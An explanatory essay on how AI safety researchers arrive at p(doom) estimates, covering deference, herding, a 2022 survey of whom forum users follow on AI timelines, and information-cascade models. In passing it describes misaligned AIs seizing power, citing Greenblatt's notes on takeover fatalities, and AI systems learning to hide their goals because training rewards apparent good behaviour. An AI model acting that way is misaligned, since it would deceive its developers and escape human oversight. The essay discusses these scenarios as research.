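# Herding and deference in AI catastrophe estimates within the safety community

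## The estimates and the two kinds of belief behind them

Some people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) think it could end humanity, and many of them state a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The term seems to go back to the programmer Tim Tyler, who used it in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum whose members like to state their beliefs as probabilities. It spread beyond that circle in 2023, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, began to warn the public.

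Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are common in the safety community, meaning the researchers, funders and forum participants who work on catastrophic risk from AI or regularly discuss it. Many of them have ties to "rationalist" forums such as LessWrong or to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. They read each other's posts and often know each other's estimates, so a person's estimate may be an independent judgement or may partly repeat someone else's. Deference means changing one's belief because of what another person believes, rather than because of that person's reasons. Herding is a broader term for any movement of stated estimates toward other people's, whatever the motive.

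### The range of public figures

In September 2026 p(doom) reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Hubinger's estimate with older ones from Hinton and from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also published lists of estimates that month.

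| Who | Figure | Event | Time limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom", no definition | none | Scribner, September 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | the next decade | Axios, September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "doom", no definition | none | Scribner, from CNN, August 2026 |
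| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios, from a 2025 interview |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | over 95% | human extinction | none | Shendruk, September 2026 |

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, gives a still higher estimate. Scribner reports it as 99.99%, while Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports it as 99%. Field's figure leaves humanity a 1 in 100 chance of avoiding catastrophe, 100 times the chance Scribner's leaves.

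### Which doom, and by when

Most rows of the table have no time limit, which alone makes them hard to compare. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed some of the things people can mean by the term. They may mean that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200. They may also mean that everyone dies soon after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) or superintelligence, in which case the figure leaves out the chance that anyone builds it. Time limits can also change when other people report an estimate. Hubinger wrote of "the next decade" in September 2026, which runs to 2036. Shendruk quotes his sentence and a few lines later describes it as a chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030.

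The choice of event matters as much. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who invented one of the standard methods for training chatbots, published several probabilities in 2023. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reprints two of them. He put 20% on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% on humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period. Either figure could be quoted as his p(doom).

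Ryan Greenblatt gives the clearest example of one view yielding very different numbers. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he supposes that misaligned AIs, meaning systems that go badly against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power. Even then, he puts literal extinction at only about 25% likely, with an expected death toll of about half of living people. He reasons that keeping humans alive would take a minute share of the AIs' resources, so even a very slight motive to do it could be enough, and he thinks some slight motive is about 85% likely. Someone who agrees with him and puts takeover at 40% can truthfully answer "40%" to a question about losing control and "10%" to a question about extinction. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort, and the 25% depends heavily on his estimate for motive. One commenter accepted the structure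 of the argument but gave no more than 10–15% to the AIs caring even a little, which would bring the probability of extinction much closer to that of takeover.

A few people state which outcomes their estimates cover. *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a reply to the book, puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, and the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at perhaps 8%. A reader who sees only "2.6%" in a list would underrate how worried the writer is.

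An estimate also depends on what the speaker assumes people will do about the danger. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single figures for this reason. One person may say 80% because she thinks the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another may say 80% because she thinks the world can but won't. Their views about what to do next would be nearly opposite.

All this makes it hard to tell from the estimates alone whether people are herding. Two people with the same beliefs can report 10% and 40%, and two people who disagree about nearly everything can both report 10%.

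### Credence, and whose judgement it contains

A p(doom) is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* complains that a stated 15% chance of AI wiping out humanity sounds like a statement about the world but isn't one. That seems right as a description, since the number measures how strongly somebody believes something. *Not Even Wrong* doesn't object to probabilities that people can check against outcomes over time, but nobody can check p(doom) that way.

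Shendruk is harsher and calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She points out that there is no agreed method and no record of past cases, so a famous expert's number rests on the expert's reputation. Hinton partly agrees, and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Guesses can still differ in quality, because some people, such as Greenblatt, publish their steps, which others can dispute. But Shendruk's point about reputation matters for herding, because when nobody can check a number against a method, a newcomer has little to go on except the arguments and other people's numbers.

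Those two inputs produce two kinds of belief. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew the distinction in the form the community now uses. An independent impression is what a person would believe if she ignored the mere fact that others believe something, though she may still use whatever reasons of theirs she knows. Her all-things-considered credence also takes into account what others believe and how trustworthy their judgement seems. In Aird's own example, his independent impression was that a permanent dystopia might well be more likely than extinction. Few people who had thought hard about such risks seemed to share that opinion, so his all-things-considered view moved some way toward the others' views.

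Suppose a researcher reads the arguments carefully and arrives at a 30% probability of AI catastrophe. She knows that several people whose judgement she trusts say 5%. She can't find a mistake in her reasoning, but she takes their disagreement as a sign that there may be one, so when a colleague asks for her p(doom), she answers 15%. Her independent impression is 30% and her all-things-considered credence is 15%.

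Whether she leaned more on her friends' view or her own depends on the averaging rule, and she probably didn't use one. If she took a weighted average of the percentages, the weight *w* on her own view solves 30*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 15, which gives 0.4 for her own view and 0.6 for her friends'. Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). Her own odds are 30 to 70, her friends' 5 to 95 and her answer 15 to 85, so by that method the weight on her own view is about 0.58.

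Her colleague hears only "15%", which he would also have heard from someone who had reached 15% alone, or from someone whose own reading gave 5% and whose friends said 30%. He doesn't learn that her own careful reading of the arguments gave her a figure six times her friends', which is the most useful thing she could have told him.

Suppose a whole group defers as she did. Before deferring, their estimates range from 2% to 60%, and each person gives a weight of 0.6 to the same respected estimate of 5%. Their answers then range from 3.8% to 27%. The spread has fallen from 58 percentage points to about 23, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Each of them may still have acted sensibly, and Aird himself makes his decisions on his all-things-considered belief. But the collected answers are less informative to anyone trying to learn from them.

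Hinton has described doing something very similar. At a Q&A in June 2024 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. He didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and he said a figure that took into account the opinions of everybody he knew would be 10 to 20%. *If Anyone Builds It* gives "more than 50 percent" as his personal estimate, while the 2026 news reports give 10–20%.

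Few people can separate the two beliefs cleanly. Commenters on Aird's post doubted that anyone can keep them apart for long, because other people's conclusions become part of what feels like one's own view. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) admits that he finds it hard to tell what he has read from what he has come up with himself, and he expects that many others have had even his own thoughts.

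### Clustering and copying

Complaints about herding usually combine two claims, that the estimates are closer together than separate judgements on such an uncertain question would be, and that this is because people copy each other. Estimates can cluster without copying, since people who read the same arguments, or who entered the field because they were already worried, may agree without ever having heard each other's numbers. Copying can also produce estimates that don't form a single cluster. If half of a group adopts Yudkowsky's figure and half adopts Hinton's, the answers are very far apart but still contain only two judgements.

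Publicly stated estimates don't cluster overall, though they may within narrower groups. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, asking how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with statements about AI risk. The survey measured attitudes, not p(doom) or timelines. On the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Across the sample, answers tended to fall into two sets of views, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. But only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from Field's own fellowship in Cambridge. Their views might be similar because they copied each other, read the same texts or joined because they already agreed, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

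Single conversations are no easier to interpret. The day after Coxon resigned, a BBC presenter asked Hinton about the claim of a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He replied that nobody knows how to estimate it and that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit reported. Hinton was responding to someone else's number, but a viewer could think that two experts had each arrived at 10%. He had, however, also named a range starting at 10% on CNN a month earlier. Similarly, when an interviewer in 2023 offered a personal range of more than 10% and less than 90%, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, said he would probably give that range too.

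It matters which of these descriptions is true because people treat the figures as testimony. *If Anyone Builds It* lists estimates from a dozen or so scientists and grants that the numbers may be nowhere near reality, but still asks readers to treat them as reports of an emergency from experts across the field. The same page complains that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) numbers "a bit like baseball cards". If so, some of the dozen estimates may not be independent. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, tells outsiders they can probably trust an expert consensus, and finds none here. That rule would mislead them if a consensus appeared because most of the experts had followed a few.

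Newcomers are especially exposed. Gowers had long worried more about climate change, and he looked into AI partly because he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him. That is a reasonable response, but how strong it should be depends on how many of those people had worked the question out for themselves. Career advisers also pass numbers on. A commenter under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* recalled that 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, had in 2017 estimated the risk of a severe catastrophe at between 1% and 10% over the next hundred years. The commenter worried that readers fix on the lowest number in such a range. Funders face the same problem with more money at stake, since five advisers who all say 10% make a stronger case for a grant if they didn't get that figure from each other. Someone replying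 to Aird raised a related worry about careers. If everyone acts on much the same all-things-considered view, the community may put too much of its effort into whichever scenario most people consider most likely.

### Why the evidence comes mostly from timelines

Direct measurements of deference date from 2021 to 2023 and mostly concern AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Timelines are the closest topic to p(doom) on which people have been asked whom they follow, and they affect p(doom) estimates. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, put his p(doom) at about 20%, based partly on a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade and a better than even chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. If someone took the first of these probabilities from a respected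 forecaster, her p(doom) would rest partly on deference, even if she had thought hard about the second.

The analogy weakens at the second input. A person can defer on when powerful AI will arrive and hold firm views of her own on whether anyone could control it, or the reverse. Timeline forecasters can also argue over trends in computing power and measured capabilities, and some of their predictions can be checked when the dates arrive. With p(doom) there is much less to check, which might lead people to defer to each other more. It might also make the figures harder to copy, since two people who both say "doom" often don't mean the same event. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and a rate of deference found for timelines in 2022 can't simply be applied to the p(doom) figures of 2026.

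## What deferring means, and whom people say they defer to

The researcher who worked out a 30% chance of catastrophe and told her colleague 15% had moved partway toward her friends' 5%. She could have used their figure in other ways, all of which people in the safety community call "deferring". Some would bring her estimate closer to theirs, and others would push it further away.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022), Clarke asked people to say whose timelines they were repeating. A commenter, aaron_mai, replied that "deferring" was unclear, since it could mean adopting the other person's probability outright, moving your own probability toward it, or treating it as evidence to weigh against what you believed before. Clarke answered that the forum's own definition was closest to treating it as evidence.

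### What happens to the number

If the researcher adopts her friends' figure, she moves from 30% to 5%, and if she moves halfway, she ends up at 17.5%. To treat the 5% as evidence, she needs to know what her friends believed before they looked into AI. Suppose they all started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and so did she. Her friends are now at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, so whatever they learned multiplied their odds by about 5.2. That multiplier is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If she hasn't seen what they saw, she can apply the same multiplier to her own odds of 3 to 7, which gives odds of about 2.2 to 1, or a probability of 69%.

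So friends who worry much less than she does have given her a reason to worry more than twice as much. The result is odd but correct. She and her friends each found evidence pointing toward catastrophe, and until she talked to them she had only counted her own. It does depend heavily on where everyone started:

| What she does with her friends' 5% | Her new estimate |
|---|---|
| Adopts it | 5% |
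| Moves halfway toward it | 17.5% |
| Treats it as evidence, everyone having started at 1% | 69% |
| Treats it as evidence, everyone having started at 5% | 30% |
| Treats it as evidence, everyone having started at 10% | 17% |
| Treats it as evidence, everyone having started at 50% | 2% |

If everyone started at 5%, her friends learned nothing that changed their estimate, so she has no reason to change hers. If everyone started at 50%, she and her friends each found strong evidence against catastrophe, and combining that evidence puts her estimate below both her current figure and theirs.

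A commenter called Emrik made this argument in June 2022 under Joey's *Deference Culture in EA* (2022), an essay about how much effective altruists rely on each other's conclusions. Emrik was answering Stefan Schubert, who thinks people should give others' beliefs about the effects of an action the same weight as their own. Emrik's argument requires that the other person reasons as well as you do, started from the same probability, hasn't seen your evidence, and has evidence independent of yours.

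The rule that aaron_mai proposed is simpler. A listener with no evidence of her own multiplies her odds by the other person's odds. This assumes that the other person started at 50%, because only then do someone's stated odds equal the strength of their evidence. Under this rule, two p(doom) estimates of 10% would combine to about 1%. If both people had instead started at 1% and had separate evidence, their estimates should combine to 55%. Nobody has established the right starting probability for AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks of AI as one more technology may start far below 1%, and someone who thinks of it as a new and more capable species may start far above that.

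Emrik's conditions about separate evidence will often fail in a community whose members read the same posts. If the researcher's friends read exactly what she read and arrived at 5%, they have no new facts about AI to give her. Their estimate still raises the chance that she made a mistake, so it's sensible for her to move toward them. Whether she should move closer or further away therefore depends on what they've read that she hasn't, which she can't learn from the number alone.

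People can also move away from an estimate because of who gave it. Geoffrey Miller, replying to Clarke, called this "anti-deference". His example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who argues that deep learning systems can't lead to AGI. If nobody in AI safety takes Marcus seriously, people may react to his scepticism by expecting AGI even sooner than they did. The evidence justifies this reaction only if Marcus would be more likely to voice his doubts when AGI is near than when it is far away, which is hard to believe.

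### Someone who knows better, and someone in charge

People also go along with views for reasons other than trying to get the answer right. Cotton-Barratt's essay *Deferring* (May 2022), which is about deference in general rather than p(doom) or timelines, distinguishes epistemic deferring from deferring to authority. Epistemic deferring means giving more weight to someone else's view than to one's own because that person is in a position to know better, as a patient does with a doctor. Deferring to authority means going along with a view because of a formal or social expectation, as an employee does when she puts up a fire alarm because her boss told her to.

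The researcher is a borderline case of epistemic deferring, because whether her friends' view outweighs her own depends on the averaging rule. Cotton-Barratt does allow for partial deferring. His example is someone who would take the job her friends and family prefer if she found the choice close, but not if she had a clear preference.

A boss can tell an employee what to work on but can't really tell her what to believe. Cotton-Barratt worries that people slide from deferring about their work to deferring about their beliefs without noticing, and end up believing things that were only supposed to be operating assumptions. Suppose an organisation plans its work on the assumption that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. A new employee reasonably works to that plan, since a team needs one. After a year of meetings she tells a friend that she expects powerful AI by 2030, and the friend takes this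 as an expert's forecast.

Status can have the same effect without anyone giving an order. Cotton-Barratt describes people who adopt a high-status person's view to gain acceptance or to seem to have "cool beliefs". This is easy to miss because the high-status person often does know more, and the follower can honestly give that as a reason. High-status people may also encourage it by accident, because a junior colleague who seems to have reached the same view independently looks like someone with good judgement. That gives junior people a reason to present a borrowed view as their own.

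Cotton-Barratt thinks effective altruists add to the problem by being reluctant to ask for obedience. Groups still need to coordinate, and when nobody will say "do it this way even if you disagree", people press each other to agree. This is his own reading of the community, and he gives no data on how often it happens. If he is right, some of the agreement on p(doom) within an organisation may come from its need for a common plan. An outsider counting opinions may therefore learn nothing about AI from people who absorbed their employer's planning assumption, whereas people who followed the best forecaster they could find would pass on what that forecaster knew.

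### Deferring without noticing

Deference is harder to correct for when people don't notice they are doing it, and Emrik argued in another comment of October 2022 that they often don't. Suppose someone says that AI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons. The listener thinks the reasons persuaded her, but she may have used them as an excuse to adopt the speaker's conclusion. Emrik called such reasons "disguised testimonial evidence", testimony being what one takes on trust. Clarke replied that he had done something like this many times.

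Suppose a famous researcher tells a newcomer that AI systems will probably learn to hide their goals, because training rewards the appearance of good behaviour. The newcomer raises her p(doom) from 5% to 20% and says the argument convinced her. If an unknown student had made the same argument in the same words, she might have moved only to 8%. Then the argument accounts for 3 of the 15 percentage points and the researcher's standing for the other 12. Some of those 12 may be justified, since a famous researcher would probably know if the argument had an obvious flaw. But the newcomer counts all 15 as her own reasoning, and if a colleague asks for her independent impression, she'll say 20%.

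Emrik added that arguments pass through strong filters before they reach anyone. A speaker may leave out counterarguments he knows, and whatever led the listener to him rather than to somebody who disagrees is also a filter. A person could weigh every argument she hears fairly and still end up near the views of her circle, because her circle chose the arguments.

Evan Gaensbauer, a commenter under the same post, once tried to trace a belief to its source. In 2018 over a dozen people told him that AI was about to reach some threshold of capability. When he asked why they thought so, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying it. He spoke to a couple of those people, who said that smart people they knew were saying it and that they had heard it from Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, though Gaensbauer has forgotten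 what the threshold was. It bothered Gaensbauer that almost none of the people he asked could or would explain the reasoning, so he couldn't have told a good forecast from a bad one by asking them.

Cotton-Barratt's essay adds that people who don't keep track of why they believe something may not notice when they have learned enough to stop deferring, because the borrowed figure now feels like a starting point. A researcher who took 10% from a mentor in her first month may still judge new arguments years later by how far they should move her from that figure.

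### The survey of October 2022

Clarke suspected that the community's knowledge of AI timelines came from the same ten or so people, and he posted a link to a short survey to find out who they were. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, March 2023) reports the answers of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, which Clarke analysed with a colleague, McCaffary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with unusually short timelines who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had suggested the idea. The survey remains the most direct evidence on who follows whom in the community, but it covers only timelines, not p(doom).

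Respondents named the person or source they deferred to most on timelines, then their second and third choices. They could name themselves if they relied on their own "inside view" or independent impression. Clarke asked only for names, not reasons.

The two most common responses were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and had written the "bio anchors" report, which estimates when developers could afford to train a transformative AI by comparing the computation required with the computation that brains and evolution use. The next most common were Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Each of these four was at least roughly twice as common as any response below them, so respondents named Cotra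 at least about four times as often as anyone outside these five people.

A simple tally counts first, second and third choices equally, so Clarke and McCaffary also computed a weighted score, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The order changed a little, but the respondent's own view and Cotra remained the top two, followed by the same four people.

They then regrouped the answers, because some of the people named rely on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report went into one group, which Clarke loosely labelled "Open Philanthropy". Yudkowsky was grouped with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. Kokotajlo had his own group, as did the respondents' own views, and everyone else went into a fifth. Someone who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano therefore named three people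 from one group, and her timeline may rest on something closer to one and a half independent opinions than three. Clarke says other groupings would have been possible.

More respondents named their own view than he expected, and they named a wider range of people than he expected. They gave less weight than he expected to Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, and to Katja Grace's surveys of machine-learning researchers, though he thought that was for the best. A commenter pointed out that Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends, had given more weight to Metaculus and to a forecasting team called Samotsvety, and less to Cotra. The forum users mostly followed individuals from their own community, even though pooled forecasts were freely available.

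### How far to trust the answers

Clarke lists three limits. The respondents chose to take part and probably don't represent forum users, let alone everyone whose decisions depend on timelines. The answers also give very little information about weights, since someone who gives her own reading 90% of the weight and Cotra 10% would answer the same way as someone who splits them 51 to 49. Finally, the line between deferring and having an independent impression is vague, and respondents may have drawn it in different places. They may disagree, for example, about whether half an hour with the bio anchors report is enough to make its conclusion one's own.

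Respondents who overstate their independence would inflate the count for "own view". Clarke suspected that people with inside views had been keener to respond, partly because it's "cool" to have one. A commenter thought even anonymous respondents might not want to admit to themselves that they lacked one, so the results might better answer "Who do people claim to defer to?" One respondent's later account supports this. They couldn't remember whether they had put "inside view" on the form, but thought they probably would have. Instead of an inside view, they wrote, they had disagreements with other people's methods, an unprincipled weighing of other people's forecasts, and intuitions picked up partly by spending time around a group. They thought Cotra's dates and Kokotajlo's much earlier ones had indirectly influenced them, although they would have given both less weight if they had come across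 the methods on their own.

Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular names on the list themselves defer to Cotra or to others near the top. Both errors would make the tally understate deference. The tally could instead overstate it if people who like to think about whom they follow were more likely to answer a survey on the subject.

Even a respondent who sincerely deferred to Cotra may not have had her current figure. In a forum exchange about timelines, Kokotajlo remembered the median in her report as 2050 and thought it might since have come down to 2045. The person he was arguing with checked and found 2055. If two people who debate timelines can differ over the date in the community's favourite forecast, less attentive readers are probably following several versions of it. Cotton-Barratt had noted that new views take time to reach the people who defer, so a community can keep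 repeating a figure after its source has dropped it.

The ranking might look different for p(doom). Yudkowsky is much better known for thinking that AI catastrophe is almost certain (his post "Death with Dignity" appeared six months before the survey) than for any timeline estimate. Cotra's influence on timelines came from a long report with a method that others could reuse. Forecasters can't as easily rerun Yudkowsky's argument with their own numbers, so those who defer to him on p(doom) may have to accept more of his judgment.

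### What people say about their own estimates

Kokotajlo tried to measure the gap between people's own views and the views they reach after deferring. In 2021 he published a thought experiment about what AI developers could build with a trillion times more computing power and the ideas of 2020. He polled readers for their inside views and their all-things-considered views, and later reported that the inside views implied notably shorter timelines. He took this as weak evidence that people in the community had lengthened their timelines by following each other.

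"Weak" seems right, because Kokotajlo gave no figures when he cited the result, and the respondents were readers of a post that made short timelines look plausible. The poll also can't show that deferring made anyone's timelines worse. The longer timelines may have been more accurate if the people they deferred to knew something they didn't. Still, the poll suggests that deferring led these readers to less alarming dates than the ones they reached by themselves.

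Kokotajlo has also described his own case. While going through reasons why a trillion-fold increase might not be enough for transformative AI, he considered the opinions of academic AI scientists, economists and financial markets. He dismissed them with an expletive, then conceded that he had grudgingly lengthened his timelines slightly because of them.

Accounts of deferring on p(doom) are rarer. In Hinton's account, other people's opinions lowered his figure, the same direction as in Kokotajlo's poll. In early 2023 an employee of 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, explained their estimate of about 5% for an existential catastrophe from AI this century. The employee partly defers "at a discount" to people who know a great deal about AI and give high estimates, and also finds those people's arguments persuasive, which leads to a lower but still fairly high probability. The employee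 then lowers it again, out of worry that the social environment around AI safety in the San Francisco Bay Area pushes estimates up. This last step is the opposite of hidden deference, because the employee has noticed the group's possible influence and is trying to correct for it.

The employee also saw a problem with the method, since discounting gives worried experts a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a listener puts the risk at 2% from her own reading and gives an expert's figure a weight of 0.1. An expert who honestly says 30% moves her to 4.8%. If he wants her to end up at 10%, he has to say 82%. Someone replied that the incentive could exist but that they didn't see it at work, and it would be hard to detect, because an expert who exaggerated would look just like one who was very worried.

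Deference can also raise an estimate. Emrik read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on reasoning and AI, in 2014 and 2015, and felt that the case for unfriendly AI made sense. Looking back in 2022, Emrik thought this had mostly been deference, because Yudkowsky was so clearly smarter on such questions. Deference can put a person's stated figure above or below their own view, depending on whom they listen to, and a handful of accounts can't show which is more common.

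Members of the community also disagree about how much they defer. Joey, whose essay was about effective altruism in general, often met highly involved people who deferred on which cause to support or which career to choose without having looked into the question. Kokotajlo doubted that they defer more than graduate students or law students do, and thought they were just much more likely to say so. Another commenter answered that the community defers a lot by the standards it claims to follow. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had found this frustrating, particularly on AI timelines. Schubert thought that many effective altruists defer too little. These are all impressions from June 2022. If Kokotajlo is right that members are more open about deferring, the safety community may look more prone to herding than other groups partly for that reason.

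Nobody appears to have repeated Clarke's survey between 2024 and 2026, for timelines or for p(doom). The organisers of a summit on existential risk polled attendees in February 2026 and published 59 people's probabilities and dates, but nothing on whose views those people followed. In 2022 aaron_mai suggested a study that would have gone further than Clarke's. Participants would state a probability for some claim about AI, see the judgement of an expert or a layperson, and state their probability again, so that researchers could measure how far each kind of speaker moved them. The study would be cheap to run, but there is no sign that anyone has done it.

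## Information cascades and double counting

The people Gaensbauer questioned in 2018 expected an AI milestone because people they trusted expected it, and those people were trusting someone else. Economists began to model chains like this in the early 1990s. They found that a long series of sensible people, each learning from those before them, can settle on a wrong answer even when their combined evidence is more than enough to find the right one.

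### How a cascade starts

The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). People decide one at a time whether to adopt a practice that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets one private clue, which is correct with probability *p* greater than one half. Everyone sees what earlier people chose but not their clues.

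Suppose *p* is 0.7. Ann goes first and has only her clue, so she adopts if it is favourable. Bob sees her adopt and infers that her clue was favourable. If his own clue is favourable too, he adopts. If it is unfavourable, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carol sees that Ann and Bob both adopted the practice. If it is good, this happens 59.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.7, plus half of 0.7 × 0.3 for the coin toss). If it is bad, this happens 19.5% of the time. So before Carol looks at her own clue, she should put the probability that the practice is good at about 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. An unfavourable clue lowers this to 57% and a favourable one raises it to 88%. Both are above one half, so she adopts either way.

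Dan, who comes next, therefore learns nothing about her clue from her choice. He is in the same position she was, so he also adopts regardless of his own clue, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, a sequence in which people rationally follow earlier choices and so stop revealing their own information. If Ann and Bob had chosen differently, their clues would have cancelled out and Carol would have started afresh, as Ann did. A cascade would still be likely to start soon. With *p* at 0.7, the chance that no cascade has begun is 21% after two people and about 4% after four.

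Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch give a formula for the probability that the cascade is right, *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. When *p* is 0.7, the probability is about 75%, so roughly a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong answer even though nobody in them has made a mistake. The table compares this with other ways of using the same clues.

| How people decide, when each clue is right 70% of the time | Chance of the right answer |
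|---|---|
| One person uses only her own clue | 70% |
| A person late in the queue follows the cascade | 75% |
| The same, but Ann's clue is right 71% of the time | 71% |
| The same as the second row, but people whose evidence is tied follow their own clue instead of tossing a coin | 84% |
| People pool 3 clues | 78% |
| People pool 11 clues | 92% |
| People pool 21 clues | 97% |

Someone who sees the choices of a thousand people before her is only five percentage points more likely to be right than someone who decides alone, and three people who share their clues are more likely to be right than either.

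Ann's extra percentage point makes the queue less accurate. When Bob's clue disagrees with hers, he now follows her instead of tossing a coin, because her clue is slightly better. Everyone else follows her too, so the whole queue's answers depend on her clue alone. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field, call people like Ann "fashion leaders". A community that listens first to its most respected member can lose accuracy this way unless that member knows much more than the others.

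The row about tied evidence shows that some stubbornness is useful, because people who follow their own clue when either choice would be reasonable reveal what they know. The survey describes the same benefit from overconfident people, who overrate their own clues and so let those who come after them learn from their choices.

A cascade is also easy to break because it rests on evidence only slightly stronger than one person's clue. One new piece of public evidence can be enough to make the next person consider her own clue again. Conformity that comes from fear of punishment or of looking odd is much harder to break, since new evidence doesn't remove the punishment.

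### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with two urns. The experimenters chose one urn without revealing which, and each of six participants privately saw one draw from it. Each draw had a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right urn. The participants guessed the urn aloud in turn and earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses gave later participants a reason to follow them.

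In the model, people always follow a cascade once it starts, but participants went against it more than 25% of the time when their own draw contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time even when their draw agreed with it. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran their own experiment to test whether people follow for the reasons the model gives. They found little sign that people do, and a much simpler rule, "follow your own signal", explained their data better.

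Six people is also a short sequence. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people, long enough that a cascade should form in almost every one and last to the end. A cascade formed in every sequence but lasted in only 25 of them, about 8%. Usually somebody broke it, another formed, and somebody broke that too. The people who broke a cascade had a draw that contradicted it 84% of the time, so a break gave the people after them information. Cascades that reversed went from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

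People in these experiments gave their own evidence more weight than would have maximized their own chances of winning, and this made the group's judgments more accurate. The same may not hold in the safety community. The participants were strangers with equally good clues, and none had an established reputation on the question. A newcomer who disagrees with Christiano has more reason to doubt her own view than a student who disagrees with three other students about an urn.

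### What an exact probability gives away

Carol's choice hid her clue because she had only two options. If she had stated a probability instead, she would have said 57% or 88%, and Dan would have known which clue she had. If everybody in the queue did this, no clue would be lost. Ann would say 70%. Bob would say 84% if his clue agreed with hers and 50% if it didn't, and each person after them could work out the newest clue from the change in the number. The eleventh person would have eleven clues and be right 92% of the time.

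Information cascades need choices that stay the same when a person's evidence changes slightly (Bikhchandani et al., 2021). If every small change in evidence changes what people do, their actions keep revealing information to others. A p(doom) is a number from 0 to 100%, and in principle it should move with every argument a person hears. The classic cascade should therefore not form among people who report exact probabilities, and anyone who calls agreement on p(doom) an "information cascade" in the economists' sense has to explain why one would form.

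In Abhijit Banerjee's 1992 model of herding, people choose any point on a line but get a reward only for choosing exactly the right one. They copy each other's points because a near miss earns nothing. Forecasters normally want to be close, so the model describes them poorly, though it might fit someone who mostly wants to give the accepted figure.

Rounding is a likelier cause. The survey gives an example where people can only answer 0%, 50% or 100%, and the penalty grows with the square of the error. If each person's clue is right 70% of the time, Ann's best answer is 50% whichever clue she has, because the penalty for being wrong at 0% or 100% is so large. Bob learns nothing from her answer, so he also answers 50%, as does everyone after him. With five evenly spaced answers, the typical error falls from 50 percentage points to less than 20.

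Allowing more answers helps much less when the evidence is weak. If the clues are right only 51% of the time, having 49 permitted answers instead of three brings no improvement. Forty-nine answers are about two percentage points apart, which is already more precise than most people are when they talk about p(doom).

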